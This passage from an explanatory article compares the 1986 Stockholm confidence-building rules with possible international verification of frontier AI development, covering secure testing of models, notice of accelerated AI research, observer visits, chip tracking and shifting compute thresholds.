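2. The developer later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.
3. Computers there use the commitment to confirm that these are the original data, then run the inspectors' tests.
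4. Only the result leaves the building.

This also protects the inspectors' secrets. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

The non-profit OpenMined, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a simpler version that uses security features in existing chips. Harack thinks companies could use it at scale now for commercial models, but he would not trust it to protect state secrets from the United States or China. He expects a more robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

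Automated checking would suit some questions better than others. A computer can show whether a model passed a test without revealing the model. But METR's conclusion about Anthropic relied partly on interviews, forecasts and other evidence that had several plausible interpretations, so someone had to see that evidence to judge it.

### The Stockholm rules rewritten for an AI milestone

Suppose several governments, including the United States and China, agreed to notify one another when a developer in their territory expected AI to double the pace of its research. The AI rules in this table are invented.

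| Part | Stockholm, 1986 | AI version | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Progress at twice the earlier rate, for developers that train with more than 10²⁶ operations | The compute figure holds for now; the doubling is too hard to measure |
| Notice | 42 days | 42 days before the developer expects to reach the milestone | Partly, because nobody sets the date |
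| Form | Troops, weapons, area and dates | Chips used for AI research, models used, human role and method of measuring progress | Mostly |
| Observers | Two from each state at larger exercises | A team from a jointly chosen institute, for several weeks | Yes, if both sides trust the institute |
| Challenge inspection | Entry within 36 hours, for up to 48 hours | The same, at one data centre | For chips, but not for research |
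| Quota | Three a year for each state | One a year for every five large data centres | Yes, if states declare their sites honestly |
| Restricted areas | Sensitive points and installations | Model weights, code and training methods | No, unless tests can protect secrets |

The compute figure in the threshold would exempt small companies from having to measure their progress, but it would not solve the problem of how to measure the doubling.

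Notice is difficult because research can speed up without anyone deciding when, whereas a general chooses the start of an exercise. METR's assessment, published in November 2026, described an acceleration that had begun about a year earlier. Anthropic's threshold includes progress the company expects, so a forecast could serve as notice, but a company could avoid notifying by forecasting cautiously. Governments might do better to require notice of decisions that have a date, such as starting a very large training run or giving a new model a major role in research.

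The form would be the easiest part to keep. If Google had needed to complete one in October, it would have had to state how it measured "end-to-end" acceleration and how much computing power it gave to automated research. Its answers could still have been wrong, but other governments could have compared them with Anthropic's.

METR's visit to Anthropic shows that observers can work inside a laboratory, but the terms were closer to Helsinki's voluntary invitations than to Stockholm's mandatory ones. Anthropic chose to admit the team and controlled what the team could publish. Midway through the visit, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Under a Stockholm-style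 rule, the developer would have to admit observers and show them an agreed minimum, even if it disliked their previous report.

A short-notice inspection would be less useful than it was for tanks, because a developer could delete records in minutes. Inspectors could still count the hardware, since 30,000 chips and their cooling equipment would be hard to remove. They could also check the developer's records if it had made cryptographic commitments earlier. Judging whether AI had doubled the pace of research would take much longer than 48 hours, since METR needed eleven weeks with the company's co-operation.

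A fixed quota of three inspections would favour countries with many data centres, just as the Stockholm Document's quota favoured countries with large armies. The Vienna Document's quota for evaluation visits, which grew with the number of military units, is a better model. Restricted areas would be harder to adapt to AI. A Soviet officer could keep visitors out of a radar station and still show them the exercise, but a laboratory's main secrets, its training methods and internal results, are also the evidence inspectors need.

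### Private owners, copied models and better algorithms

Companies own most advanced AI, and unlike an army they can challenge their government's orders in court and may not tell it everything. But governments can legally require companies to co-operate, as the EU and California have begun to do, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already subjects privately owned chemical plants to international inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity. The Stockholm rules similarly required a host country to announce exercises on its territory even if all the troops were foreign.

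Copying is harder to deal with. A tank division that leaves its base is no longer there, but a developer can send a model abroad and keep the original, so finding a model in one place does not show that it is absent elsewhere. The usual reply is to track chips, because developing an advanced model or running it for millions of users takes thousands of them. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit most of their methods to activities of this size. Those methods could miss a small group misusing a copied model, or a developer that learned to spread its training over many ordinary computers.

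More efficient algorithms gradually weaken any fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, below even the European threshold. Lowering the threshold to keep up would eventually cover small companies and university laboratories.

Baker and colleagues accept that governments probably cannot indefinitely prevent a particular ability from spreading. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new abilities and prepare defences before others acquired them. If governments needed more time to prepare, they could slow the spread by limiting chip production or the largest experiments with algorithms, at considerable cost.

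For that purpose, a threshold would have to change as the technology does. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission adjust the Act's compute threshold without new legislation. The Vienna Document's threshold has stayed at 9,000 troops since 1992 because every state must agree to change it.
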